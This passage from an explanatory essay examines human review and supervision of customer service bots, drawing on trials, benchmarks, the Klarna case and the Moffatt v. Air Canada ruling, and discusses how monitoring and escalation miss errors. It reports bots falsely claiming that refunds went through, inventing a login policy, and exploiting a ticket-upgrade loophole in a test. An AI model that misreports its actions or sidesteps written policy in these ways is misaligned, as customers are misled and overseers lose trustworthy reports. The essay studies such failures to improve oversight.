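The threshold model shows both the gain and the risk. Suppose ten of 1,000 drafts are wrong. The reviewer's sensitivity, d′, is 2 in the first two rows below and 3 in the last two, because a reviewer who sees only a tenth of the drafts has 200 seconds for each instead of 20 and can look things up.

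| Arrangement | Wrong drafts the reviewer sees | Catch rate | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look at all 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| Quick look at 100, with most errors among them | 7 | 38% | about 7 |
| Proper check of 100, with most errors among them | 7 | 74% | about 5 |
| Proper check of 100, with few errors among them | 2 | 58% | about 9 |

If the replies for review are selected well, the reviewer sees only seven of the ten errors but catches about five of them instead of one. A poor selection works no better than having the reviewer glance at everything. The quality of the selection therefore matters at least as much as the reviewer's attention, and the model's confidence is a doubtful basis for choosing which replies to review. A bot that has learned an out-of-date returns rule will report high confidence every time it applies the rule, so the reviewer, who might have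 recognised the error, will never see it. Sam's email about Cursor's logins could easily have skipped review for the same reason.

Selecting drafts by how much harm an error could do avoids part of this problem. A rule that sends people every draft that promises money, states a policy or changes an account doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and it would have caught Sam's reply. It would also produce many more drafts to review. Workers should also review a random sample of the drafts that the software classifies as safe. If the same confident error appears in 20 of those drafts a day and workers review 5% of them, there is a 64% chance that somebody sees it on the first day, though they still have to recognise it.

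A Swedish breast cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women tested a cautious form of selection, in which software scored each mammogram and sent most of them to one radiologist instead of the usual two. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, which may explain much of the gain. A radiologist still looked at every woman's mammogram, whereas at a service desk with one reviewer, the drafts left out of review get no human check.

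In live chat, selective review lets most customers get an immediate answer. Workers should not see drafts that are not marked for review in the same queue, because they will tend to treat the missing mark as approval, much as the students with the flight computer missed events it failed to announce. It is more honest to count these drafts as autonomous replies and measure their errors separately.

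### Pay, time and approval rates

The targets managers set affect how carefully workers check, often unintentionally. A bonus for the number of chats handled encourages workers to skip look-ups. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a bonus for correct answers, combined with feedback, led people to reject more wrong advice. Customer service managers rarely know the correct answers, but they do know them for planted drafts and could pay workers for catching those. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners on this basis. If there are too few planted drafts, the bonuses depend mostly on luck. Unless the scheme also includes good drafts and deducts for rejecting them, it encourages workers to reject anything odd.

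Paying reviewers for edits would be worse, because they can always make trivial ones, such as changing "Hello" to "Hi", and every unnecessary edit could introduce a mistake.

Reviewers also need enough time to make the checks each draft requires, because neither training nor accountability will make up for a target that is too short. Kunz and Le recommend reducing how many tasks workers handle at once while they review AI output, and rotating the job of reviewing. They did not test either measure, but the refund experiment makes the first one plausible, because it linked complacency to low accountability mainly when people had complex work and urgent tasks waiting. Time records can also reveal skipped checks. Somebody who approves refund drafts in four seconds cannot have opened the order. A longer time is weaker evidence that the worker checked the draft, because they may have spent it in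 another chat.

The override rate, the share of drafts that workers change or reject, is easy to collect but also easy to misread. Suppose three workers each review 400 drafts, of which four are wrong. Ana corrects all four and approves the rest, so her override rate is 1%. Ben approves everything, so his is 0%. Dan rewords 12 good drafts but sends all four wrong ones unchanged, so his is 3%. A manager who takes a low override rate as a sign of complacency would rank Dan as the most careful reviewer, although he caught none of the errors.

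A high approval rate can mean that the bot is usually right or that reviewers aren't reading the drafts. To tell which, the company needs a set of drafts that it knows are wrong independently of the review, either because an audit found them or because it planted them. If reviewers approve 99% of all drafts but stop 80% of the planted errors, the approval rate suggests that the bot is usually right. If they stop only 10%, the approval rate is weak evidence of the bot's quality, and the reviewers are probably not checking carefully.

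## Bots that answer customers themselves, with people on call

Every method of keeping reviewers alert takes some of their time, and customers wait while a worker reads each draft. Supervised autonomy removes that wait because the bot replies to the customer directly. The worker no longer has to approve every reply, but must notice trouble in time and then repair a conversation the bot began.

### Alibaba's trial of a supervised bot

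The best evidence on this arrangement comes from the Alibaba trial that Wang and colleagues analysed. From August 15 to 31, 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace supervised a bot, while 345 others worked without one. Software picked out the chats that the bot could attempt, which were standard problems and made up 5.8% of the total. The bot answered these chats for the workers who supervised it. Those workers handled the rest of their chats themselves, and the other group handled all of theirs.

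The bot read the order and earlier chats to infer the problem, asked the customer questions to narrow it down, and then followed the same decision trees that workers use for standard cases.

Chats that the bot could attempt were 15.5% shorter for workers who had the bot, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale where the average was about 3.6. (Wang and colleagues report 16.8%, an approximation taken directly from a logarithmic scale. The table below uses exact conversions.) Repeat contacts within seven days rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. In a second analysis, by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and was unlikely to be due to chance. These mixed results don't show that the bot solved problems as well as workers did.

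Workers who supervised the bot gave more of their attention to their own chats, which never involved the bot, and customers' ratings of those chats rose slightly, by 0.09 points. There were so many more of these chats that the gain offset the loss, and the average rating across all chats did not clearly change. A manager who looked only at that average would not have seen that one group of customers was much less satisfied.

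The bot finished only 35% of its chats alone, even though software had selected them as suitable. Judging by the shares that Wang and colleagues report, it finished almost half of its payment chats alone but fewer than one in ten of its after-sales chats, which would presumably include one about a coat with a split seam.

### When workers took over

Two algorithms monitored the bot's chats. One checked the customer's messages for signs of frustration or doubt and triggered what Wang and colleagues call an emotional escalation. The other checked for requests the bot couldn't handle, for example when a customer changed the subject, and triggered a technical escalation. Workers could also take over on their own judgment. The table compares each outcome with similar chats that workers handled from start to finish.

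| What happened | Share of the bot's chats | Chat duration | Repeat contacts | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot finished alone | 35% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |
| Technical escalation | 44% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | +50% | +6.0 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points, possibly chance | −0.52 |

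Technical escalations took longer, but customers were as satisfied as if a worker had helped them from the start. In one escalated chat that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a customer had paid 653 for a product and got only 598 back. The bot replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no problem. A worker took over, found that the missing money was a service fee, and refunded it.

That customer objected to the false reply, which gave the worker a chance to correct it. But both algorithms analyse the customer's messages, and neither compares the bot's statements with the order record. If the bot falsely promises $120 for the split seam, the customer stays calm and on topic, so nothing in the messages would prompt either algorithm to call a worker. This kind of escalation can detect unhappy customers and unusual requests, but it mostly misses errors that customers believe.

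Emotional escalations had the worst results, and Wang and colleagues give them the most attention, but they were rare. When each row is weighted by its share of chats, emotional escalations account for roughly a fifth of the total loss in ratings, and chats that no worker touched account for roughly two thirds. Faster intervention by workers would therefore leave most of the loss in place, and a bot that customers liked better would reduce it more.

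### Why late takeovers went badly

Emotional escalations usually came late in the chat. Going by the reported averages, the customer had already exchanged messages with the bot six or seven times, compared with three or four times before other kinds of takeover. By then the customer was often frustrated and may have explained the problem more than once.

Workers also put less effort into these chats. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation, compared with about ten after other kinds. They took the initiative to explain or follow up in 44% of these chats, compared with about 57% of the others. They showed just as much empathy, according to a language model that scored the transcripts, but asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, told the Tuck School of Business that workers know how hard it is to win back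 an angry customer and so try less. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. However, the gap in effort is modest and probably can't explain a drop of almost a whole point in ratings, so the customer's mood at the takeover is likely to matter more.

Workers earned no quality bonus on the bot's chats, even those they took over and finished, so they had little financial reason to take more time or care. Because this rule applied to every kind of takeover, it cannot explain why workers did least in emotional ones, but it may have lowered their effort in all of them. Wang and colleagues describe the rule as part of the new process, so it may not have applied to the workers without the bot. If it didn't, part of the overall gap in ratings could come from the missing bonus rather than the bot.

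The rows of the table are also weaker evidence than the overall results, because the chats that went wrong were not selected at random. Wang and colleagues matched each of the bot's chats to a similar one from a worker without the bot, using 12 characteristics, including the kind of problem and how upset and urgent the customer's first message sounded. Matching on the first message cannot identify customers who would have become angry later. Every chat in the emotional row involved a frustrated customer, while many of the matched chats may have gone smoothly. Some of the frustrated customers would have given a poor rating whoever answered, so the table probably exaggerates the harm.

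By contrast, the estimate for chats that the bot finished alone may understate the real loss. Customers rated these chats 0.86 points lower than matched chats, even though neither the algorithms nor the worker had detected a problem.

Matching also leaves the value of early takeovers uncertain, because workers who stepped in unprompted may have chosen the chats they thought they could save. A better test would randomly vary how much frustration triggers an escalation. To run it, the company would only have to change a threshold in the software.

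Wang and colleagues also consider having specialists supervise the bot, who might notice frustration sooner. But specialists would spend their days with customers the bot had already annoyed, and Lu doubted in the Tuck School of Business article that anyone would want such a job. Specialists could also lose touch with ordinary customer problems.

### Picking up a conversation in the middle

Someone who has only been watching a system, or hasn't been watching it at all, knows less about its current state than someone who has been operating it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Suppose Ben takes over the coat chat after seven exchanges. He needs to know what the customer wants, what the bot has found out and promised, and whether it has changed any records. A worker who had handled the chat from the beginning would know all this, but Ben has to read it while an annoyed customer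 waits and two other chats are open.

A summary from the bot would save time, but it can repeat the bot's mistake. If the summary includes a false claim that finance approved $120, Ben has less reason to check than if he had read the chat himself. A safer handover would list the changes in the company's records separately from the bot's account of them.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which includes taking over when the automation fails. People then have little practice at the task and have to do it when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An agent who takes over a customer's chat from a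 bot may have only a few seconds to catch up.

Bainbridge also argued that skills fade when people stop using them. The first supervisors of an automated plant could rely on what they had learned from running it by hand, but their successors would never have had that experience. Customer service may soon be supervised by such successors. The average worker in Alibaba's trial had been there about a year, so many who learned the job before the bot arrived may already have left. If bots take the easy chats, new workers also lose the cases they would have practised on.

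There is some recent evidence from medicine that people lose skill after they start using AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28% of the time before the centres introduced the technology and 22% afterwards. The study compared different periods, so other changes may have contributed. In customer service, by contrast, workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' trial were still faster during outages of their AI tool than they had been before they got it. But they had been using its suggestions while running every chat themselves, which is a much better way to learn than watching a bot.

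In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see how the degree of automation affects people's performance. Systems with a low degree of automation gather and display information, while more automated ones also interpret it, recommend an action, or carry the action out. As the degree of automation rose, people's routine performance improved and their workload fell, but they coped worse when the automation failed, and they knew less about what was going on. The harm was greatest when automation went beyond interpreting information to choosing an action.

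A service desk bot crosses that line when it drafts a complete reply, well before it sends replies itself. If the result carries over to customer service, suggestion mode already has much of the out-of-the-loop problem, and a tool that only displays the order date next to the 30-day limit would have less of it. But most of the experiments used simple simulations. In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning examined studies of licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control room simulator and did not find the same trade-off. Experienced people with a detailed view of their system may stay in the loop more easily.

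### The case for letting the bot answer alone

Supporters of autonomous mode can use the same evidence to argue for it. If people lose attention, accept wrong advice and take over badly, a company might do better to spend its money on checks that don't depend on a worker's alertness. The fair comparison is between autonomous bots and reviewers as they actually perform, which is often poorly.

A bot processes its four hundredth chat of the day the same way as its first, and it doesn't skip look-ups when other customers are waiting. It replies within seconds at any hour, while human approval delays every correct reply to stop the few wrong ones. As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and may eventually spoil more drafts than they fix.

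A second model can check each draft before it goes out. Suppose the bot gets ten replies in 1,000 wrong, and a checking model compares every draft with the order record and the policy. It stops seven of the wrong drafts, along with 20 good ones, and sends all 27 to a worker. Three wrong replies then reach customers, plus any that the worker fails to correct. By comparison, a worker who reads all 1,000 drafts and catches 30% of the errors lets seven through. The checking model also makes the worker's job easier, because about a quarter of the drafts they read are wrong, instead of 1%.

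These numbers are invented, but such a catch rate is plausible. In *Counting the Bandages*, a language model that checked drafts against financial statements found every planted error once it could look up enough lines. The weak point, as with human reviewers, is shared mistakes, because a checking model with similar training to the bot may miss the bot's false statements. The checking model should therefore get its facts directly from the company's records, not from the bot's draft.

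Such a check might even have stopped Sam, the Cursor bot that made up a login rule. If the software had required a written source for every statement of policy, it would have found none for this rule and held the email. A person would still have had to find out why customers were losing their connections.

Ordinary software can enforce limits no matter how persuasive the customer or the bot is. Besides rejecting any credit above $20, the shop's payment system can limit the number of credits given each day. If the bot handles 1,000 chats a day and normally gives 15 credits, a fault that made it give everyone $20 would cost $20,000, but a limit of 30 credits a day would cap the loss at $600. The software can also hold any message that claims a refund until the payment records confirm one. This rule targets the most common failure that Sadon and colleagues found, in which a model announced a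 change that the system had rejected. Payment limits don't stop a bot from promising a customer $120 that it cannot pay.

Audits of past chats can measure how many errors still reach customers. Because no customer is waiting, an auditor has time to open the records, ask a colleague and check whether a refund arrived. If an auditor properly checks 300 randomly chosen chats and finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. At three minutes per chat, this takes 15 hours.

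Audits find an error only after a customer has received it, and they are poor at finding rare but serious errors. To show that a serious error occurs in fewer than one chat in 10,000, auditors would have to read about 30,000 chats without finding one, which would take about 1,500 hours. An auditor who reads hundreds of good chats in a row may also start to miss errors, for the same reasons a reviewer does. A company can reduce these problems by auditing more of the chats about money and policy, and by planting some errors to test the auditors too.

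The case for letting a bot answer on its own is therefore strong when the right answer is in the company's records and a mistake would be small or easy to undo, as when a customer asks where a parcel is. It is much weaker when the problem is new or the answer depends on unwritten rules. None of the trials compared a bot that had all these automatic checks with a bot that had a human reviewer.

### What benchmarks show about current bots

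The more reliably a bot completes whole requests, the more of this work it can do alone. The usual tests of this are τ-bench and its successors. The retail version has 115 tasks in a simulated shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, according to *CAST* (2026). The bot has 15 tools, seven of which change records, and a language model plays the customer. In the telecom version, the simulated customer also has tools, so the bot has to guide the customer through a repair, as in real technical support. The newest release, τ³-bench, adds banking and voice calls, according to *SEATauBench* (2026).

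*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt in 2024. By November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 89% of the retail tasks and 98% of the telecom tasks in τ²-Bench. The best models now have little trouble completing these tasks on a single attempt.

At this level, flaws in the test start to matter. *J-tau* (2026) reports that τ-bench still contains tasks that nobody can solve or that have no single right outcome, and that the way it combines scores makes some models look better than they are. In one airline task, the policy did not allow changes to a cheap ticket. Claude Opus 4.5 found that it could upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. The customer got what they wanted and the bot broke no written rule, but the test counted this as a failure, and an airline might also consider it one.

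τ-bench also introduced a stricter measure, the chance that a bot succeeds on every one of k attempts at the same task. If a bot succeeds c times in n trials, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible sets of k trials in which every trial succeeded. With nine successes in ten trials and k = 5, it is 126/252, or 50%. GPT-4o scored 61% on one attempt but only 25% on eight.

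Suppose two bots each get 90% of requests right. One always handles nine of the ten kinds of request correctly and always fails on gift exchanges. The other fails one time in ten on every kind of request. If a kind of request is chosen at random and sent eight times, the predictable bot has a 90% chance of answering correctly every time, while the erratic bot has a 43% chance.

A company can learn by testing that the predictable bot fails at gift exchanges, then send those to workers and let the bot answer everything else alone. It can't do this with the erratic bot, because a successful test doesn't reliably predict what the next customer will hear, and workers can't tell which replies to check. Consistency is therefore more useful than the average success rate for deciding what a bot may do without supervision, though the average still determines how many customers get a wrong reply. Any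 bot would look bad if k were large enough, since even one that is right 99.9% of the time will fail at least once in 10,000 chats.

Recent models have improved more in consistency than in average success. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a benchmark published in August 2026, gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks that involve changing records. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of attempts, and its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was 12%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 58% and 47%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success but second by consistency, just behind Claude Opus 5. The Chinese model Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was 18%.

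GPT-6 Astra therefore fails mostly on the same tasks each time, which makes it more like the predictable bot. These tasks are business procedures, which are generally harder for the models than τ-bench's requests, and the scores can't be converted into an error rate for a shop. But the scores suggest that a company could now test the bot repeatedly on each kind of request and give it only the kinds it gets right every time.

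Such tests leave out some of what customers care about. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the failures that τ-bench reveals, including wrong information, policy breaches, unfinished transactions and misread requests. The list does not include tone, which may be where Alibaba's bot did worst. The original tasks are also in English. *J-tau* notes that an extension to five other languages relied mainly on machine translation, which made the conversations unnatural. A company that serves customers in many languages would need to run its own tests in each one.

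### Klarna's bot and the people behind it

Klarna was early to let a bot answer customers directly, and it went further than most companies. It launched the bot in February 2024. In the first month, the bot handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, according to CX Network's *Klarna closer to IPO as AI and automation boost pays off*. Klarna said repeat inquiries fell by 25% and customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11.

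These are the company's own comparisons of different periods. A customer who believes a false answer also leaves quickly and doesn't return. Still, the bot seems to have been cautious. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested it in 2024 and found that it recited the documentation and soon passed the customer to a person. He called it "underwhelming" but praised it for not making things up.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports his promise that customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna's new hiring scheme, in which freelancers choose their own hours, had only two workers at that point, and a spokesperson said the company was still "very much" putting AI first, though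 many people took Siemiatkowski's statements as an admission that the bot had failed.

In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna's bot did the work of 853 full-time workers, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Those figures don't fit Tuck School of Business's description of the company as having scaled down its AI. Klarna seems to have made people easier to reach while giving the bot more to do.

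It is hard to tell how much Klarna's bot has saved. Fintech Takes points out that the company's customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. More than half of that fall came before the bot existed. Klarna also credits AI for a 49% drop in its workforce since late 2022, but that figure covers the whole company. None of these figures measures how many replies were wrong.

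Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which the board signed in February 2026, gives the fullest recent account. The company's bot is available at all hours in more than 25 markets and 35 languages. Customers whose issue it cannot resolve can ask for a person or a callback. Klarna surveys customers after they contact first-line support to find out whether their problem was solved. It also classifies every complaint by cause and looks for unexpected increases, which could reveal an error that the bot makes repeatedly. Every week it reviews the performance of the outside firms that employ many of its service workers, and it visits those firms at least once a year.

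Klarna's customer safeguards, like Alibaba's algorithms, mostly respond to dissatisfied customers. Complaint records can show that a known error is spreading, but finding errors that nobody complains about requires auditing chats that seemed to go well.

Klarna is now extending its use of AI from answering questions to acting for customers. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage on November 17, 2026, separate from the customer service bot. It helps people shop, book and return things, and only a small group of early users has access so far, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026). If the assistant arranges a return for the wrong item, undoing it takes more work than ignoring a bad answer about returns.

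## Who answers for a wrong reply

When a wrong reply reaches a customer, the company may owe the customer compensation. Separately, the worker who approved the reply may have to answer to the company. Some laws also give the customer a right to reach a person, but that right does not restrict what the bot says.

Suppose the bot tells the customer with the split seam that the shop never gives credits after 30 days. Ben approves the reply, and she believes it. The company will owe her nothing unless she learns about the $20 credit and claims it. Ben will have to explain himself only if an audit or a complaint turns up the draft. She may also have a right to speak to a person, but she won't use it because she thinks she already has the correct answer.

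### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. According to the ruling, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight. The airline's chatbot wrote that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept such requests after travel.

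Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of C$1,630.36. Moffatt also telephoned Air Canada on the first day, within hours of getting the wrong answer, to ask about the discount. An employee put the fare at about $380 each way, but the call did not correct the error. There is no evidence that they discussed whether Moffatt could apply for the discount later.

In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the refund. It argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It never explained why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summed up the argument as a suggestion that the bot was a separate legal entity, a phrase often attributed to Air Canada itself. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable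 submission" and held that the bot was part of the website, so the airline was responsible for what the bot told customers.

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. This requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on its website. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know which part of a website was accurate and should not have to check one part against another.

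The loss was the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Moffatt claimed $880, taking $380 as the full price of each flight. Rivers added taxes and charges, which raised the two fares to $979.48, and awarded the difference of $650.88. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the total was $812.02.

### How far the ruling reaches

*Moffatt* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially". Rivers did not say what reasonable care for a chatbot would involve, for example whether thorough testing would have been enough to avoid liability.

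The tribunal also left a possible defence undecided. Air Canada relied on terms in its contract but did not produce them, so Rivers rejected the defence for lack of proof. The legal scholar Kelvin Low wondered whether the terms included a clause limiting the agreement to its written text, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer. A company that produced its terms might have more success with this defence.

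The case may not involve a language model. Air Canada gave no information about how its bot worked, and the chat took place more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The reply may have been fixed text written by an employee. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Rivers's reasoning would apply equally to a bot that generates its own sentences, since it makes no difference to the customer who or what wrote them.

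Later rulings on ordinary customer service bots seem to be rare. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) write in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* that no reported South African case had tested the question by October 2026. They expect the company that deploys the bot to be liable, and think liability may extend to AI systems run by outside service providers.

In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result, on different facts, in a case that became public in January 2026. A user asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and got false information. The chatbot insisted that the information was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The court dismissed the user's claim against the company behind the chatbot. It held that an AI cannot make a legal promise of its own, that this promise did not express the company's intention,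 and that the company had taken reasonable care, including by warning users about errors. A shop's bot that states the shop's refund policy is different, because customers have good reason to think the shop will honor what the bot tells them.

A worker's approval does not move liability away from the company. If Ben sends a customer a false reply, the company's responsibility is even plainer because the reply came from an employee. Review can help a company show that it took reasonable care, but the review records could also hurt its defence. If Ben approved refund drafts in four seconds each, a tribunal that sees the records may well conclude that nobody was checking them.

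### Errors that never lead to a claim

The test in *Moffatt* also leaves many customers who receive wrong replies without compensation. Suppose the bot falsely promises the customer $120 for the coat she bought weeks before the chat. Unlike Moffatt, who bought tickets because of what the bot said, she had already made her purchase. Under this test, she has a claim only if the promise caused her a loss, for example because she threw the coat away. Consumer law on faulty goods might entitle her to money regardless of what the bot told her.

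A wrong refusal is even less likely to cost the company anything. Say the bot wrongly tells 500 customers that they cannot have a $20 credit, and five of them find out and insist on getting it. The company pays out $100 instead of $10,000. Because the credit is discretionary, the customers might struggle to prove that they lost it. Moffatt's tribunal fees alone were also six times the value of the credit. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent expensive errors that customers notice, but much less reason to look for small ones that customers believe.

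### When the nearest worker takes the blame

A company can pay the customer and then blame whoever clicked "send". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in a 2019 article, "Moral Crumple Zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

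One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which early accounts largely blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. The control panel light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought the valve was shut. A service worker has the same problem when a bot writes "I have refunded your $120" after sending a command that the payment system rejected.

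The crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits Elish's description too. The safety board criticised both Uber and the test car's operator, but prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged the operator with negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

She was partly to blame because she had looked at her phone instead of the road, but Elish's argument does not depend on her being blameless. Punishing her did not address the decision to have one person watch an automated car for hours. Dismissing Ben would likewise leave the next reviewer at the service desk with the same 42 seconds per draft.

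There is still a good case for keeping a named person responsible. If a reply belongs to nobody, each worker can assume that someone else will catch the mistake. Le and Kunz's experiments linked feeling less accountable with more complacency, though only in imaginary jobs. A reviewer in suggestion mode also has more control than the operator in Tempe had, because the draft isn't sent until the worker acts. If every reviewer were excused because the bot wrote the words, workers would lose one of their few reasons to check replies when customers never complain.

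Responsibility should therefore depend on what the person could have done. If Ben had three minutes for the coat draft and never opened the order, the mistake is his. If the check takes a minute and his manager allowed 42 seconds, the mistake is mostly the manager's. Carla should not answer for a wrong delivery date if nobody told her where the courier posts its updates. A worker who supervises a bot live can fairly be held responsible for ignoring an alert, but hardly for a false promise that the customer saw before the worker did.

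Since 2016, British banks have had to assign areas of their business to named senior managers, who can face penalties if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent something that went wrong there. In 2018, a computer migration at the bank TSB locked many customers out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank managed its main supplier properly. A company could similarly name a manager to answer for its service bot, including the model, the time reviewers get and the share of errors they catch. That manager could change the conditions that make reviewers miss errors.

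### Rules that require human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, objects to relying on human oversight. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies expect. The policies also legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can point to the person overseeing the algorithm instead of showing that it is fit for use.

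European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company could try to avoid the restriction by having a worker click to approve each decision. European regulators say that a token gesture is not enough and that the worker must have real authority to change the outcome, but a customer can't easily tell whether the review met that standard.

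Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would have a say before an agency adopted the algorithm. Green had in mind decisions such as who goes to jail or loses benefits. The procedure would be burdensome for a shop's refund bot, whose mistakes are usually cheap to fix.

The objection does apply to a company that tells customers or regulators that a person approves every reply. Such a company should be able to say what share of wrong drafts its reviewers catch. If they catch 10%, the assurance is misleading even though it is literally true.

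The requirement for a responsible person is still worth keeping when oversight is poor, because without it a company may run the same bot with nobody watching. A worker with the authority to make exceptions can also help with cases nobody foresaw when the policy was written, which even a perfectly accurate bot may handle badly. Green's demand for evidence also works better if somebody has to sign for the evidence and answer for it later. A useful rule would combine the two by requiring a named manager to measure how well the review works and to stop relying on it if it doesn't work.

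### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

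These requirements match several premises of the argument for approval, including that the worker can recognise errors and has the power to correct them. The part on automation bias requires less than the evidence suggests is necessary. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI critically, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require companies to plant errors to measure how often reviewers catch them.

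Article 14 does not cover ordinary customer service, because answering questions about parcels, refunds or logins is not among the high-risk uses the Act lists. It would cover a bank's bot that assessed whether a customer was creditworthy, or an insurer's bot that set the price of someone's health insurance. The list also includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers, so an AI system that graded Ben's reviewing could face stricter rules than the bot whose drafts he reviews.

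The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Article 50 covers customer service bots, and its disclosure rule has applied since August 2, 2026. People who interact directly with an AI system must be told so by the start of the interaction, unless it is obvious. A bot that signs its emails "Sam", as Cursor's did, would need a clear label. In suggestion mode the customer is dealing with a worker, so the rule probably does not require a label, even if the worker sends every draft unread. That customer then gets less warning than someone talking to a labelled bot, and may have no more protection.

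### The right to reach a person

In a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, 87% considered it essential for companies that use generative AI to offer a human option (Davison, 2026, *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*). Half said the technology made their interactions easier, so many want both AI and access to a person. For customers unwilling to deal with AI, the option of switching to a person was the change most likely to win them over. The survey measured what people say they want, which may differ from how often they would use it.

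California will require large companies to offer this option. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on September 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the company must make a good faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day.

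Once a worker has answered, the company must also try to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. An earlier draft would have capped waits at five minutes each and ten in total, according to an objection from the business group CalChamber (2026). The final limits give workers more time to look things up, though a company could still meet them by rushing its staff.

The law has large gaps. A company makes a good faith effort if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply. The 15-minute limit does not cover requests by email, web form or voicemail, and services with a free version are partly or wholly exempt. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The statute bars companies from presenting a bot as human but does not require the bot's answers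 to be correct. A customer in Moffatt's position would still have to rely on other laws, which the statute leaves in place.

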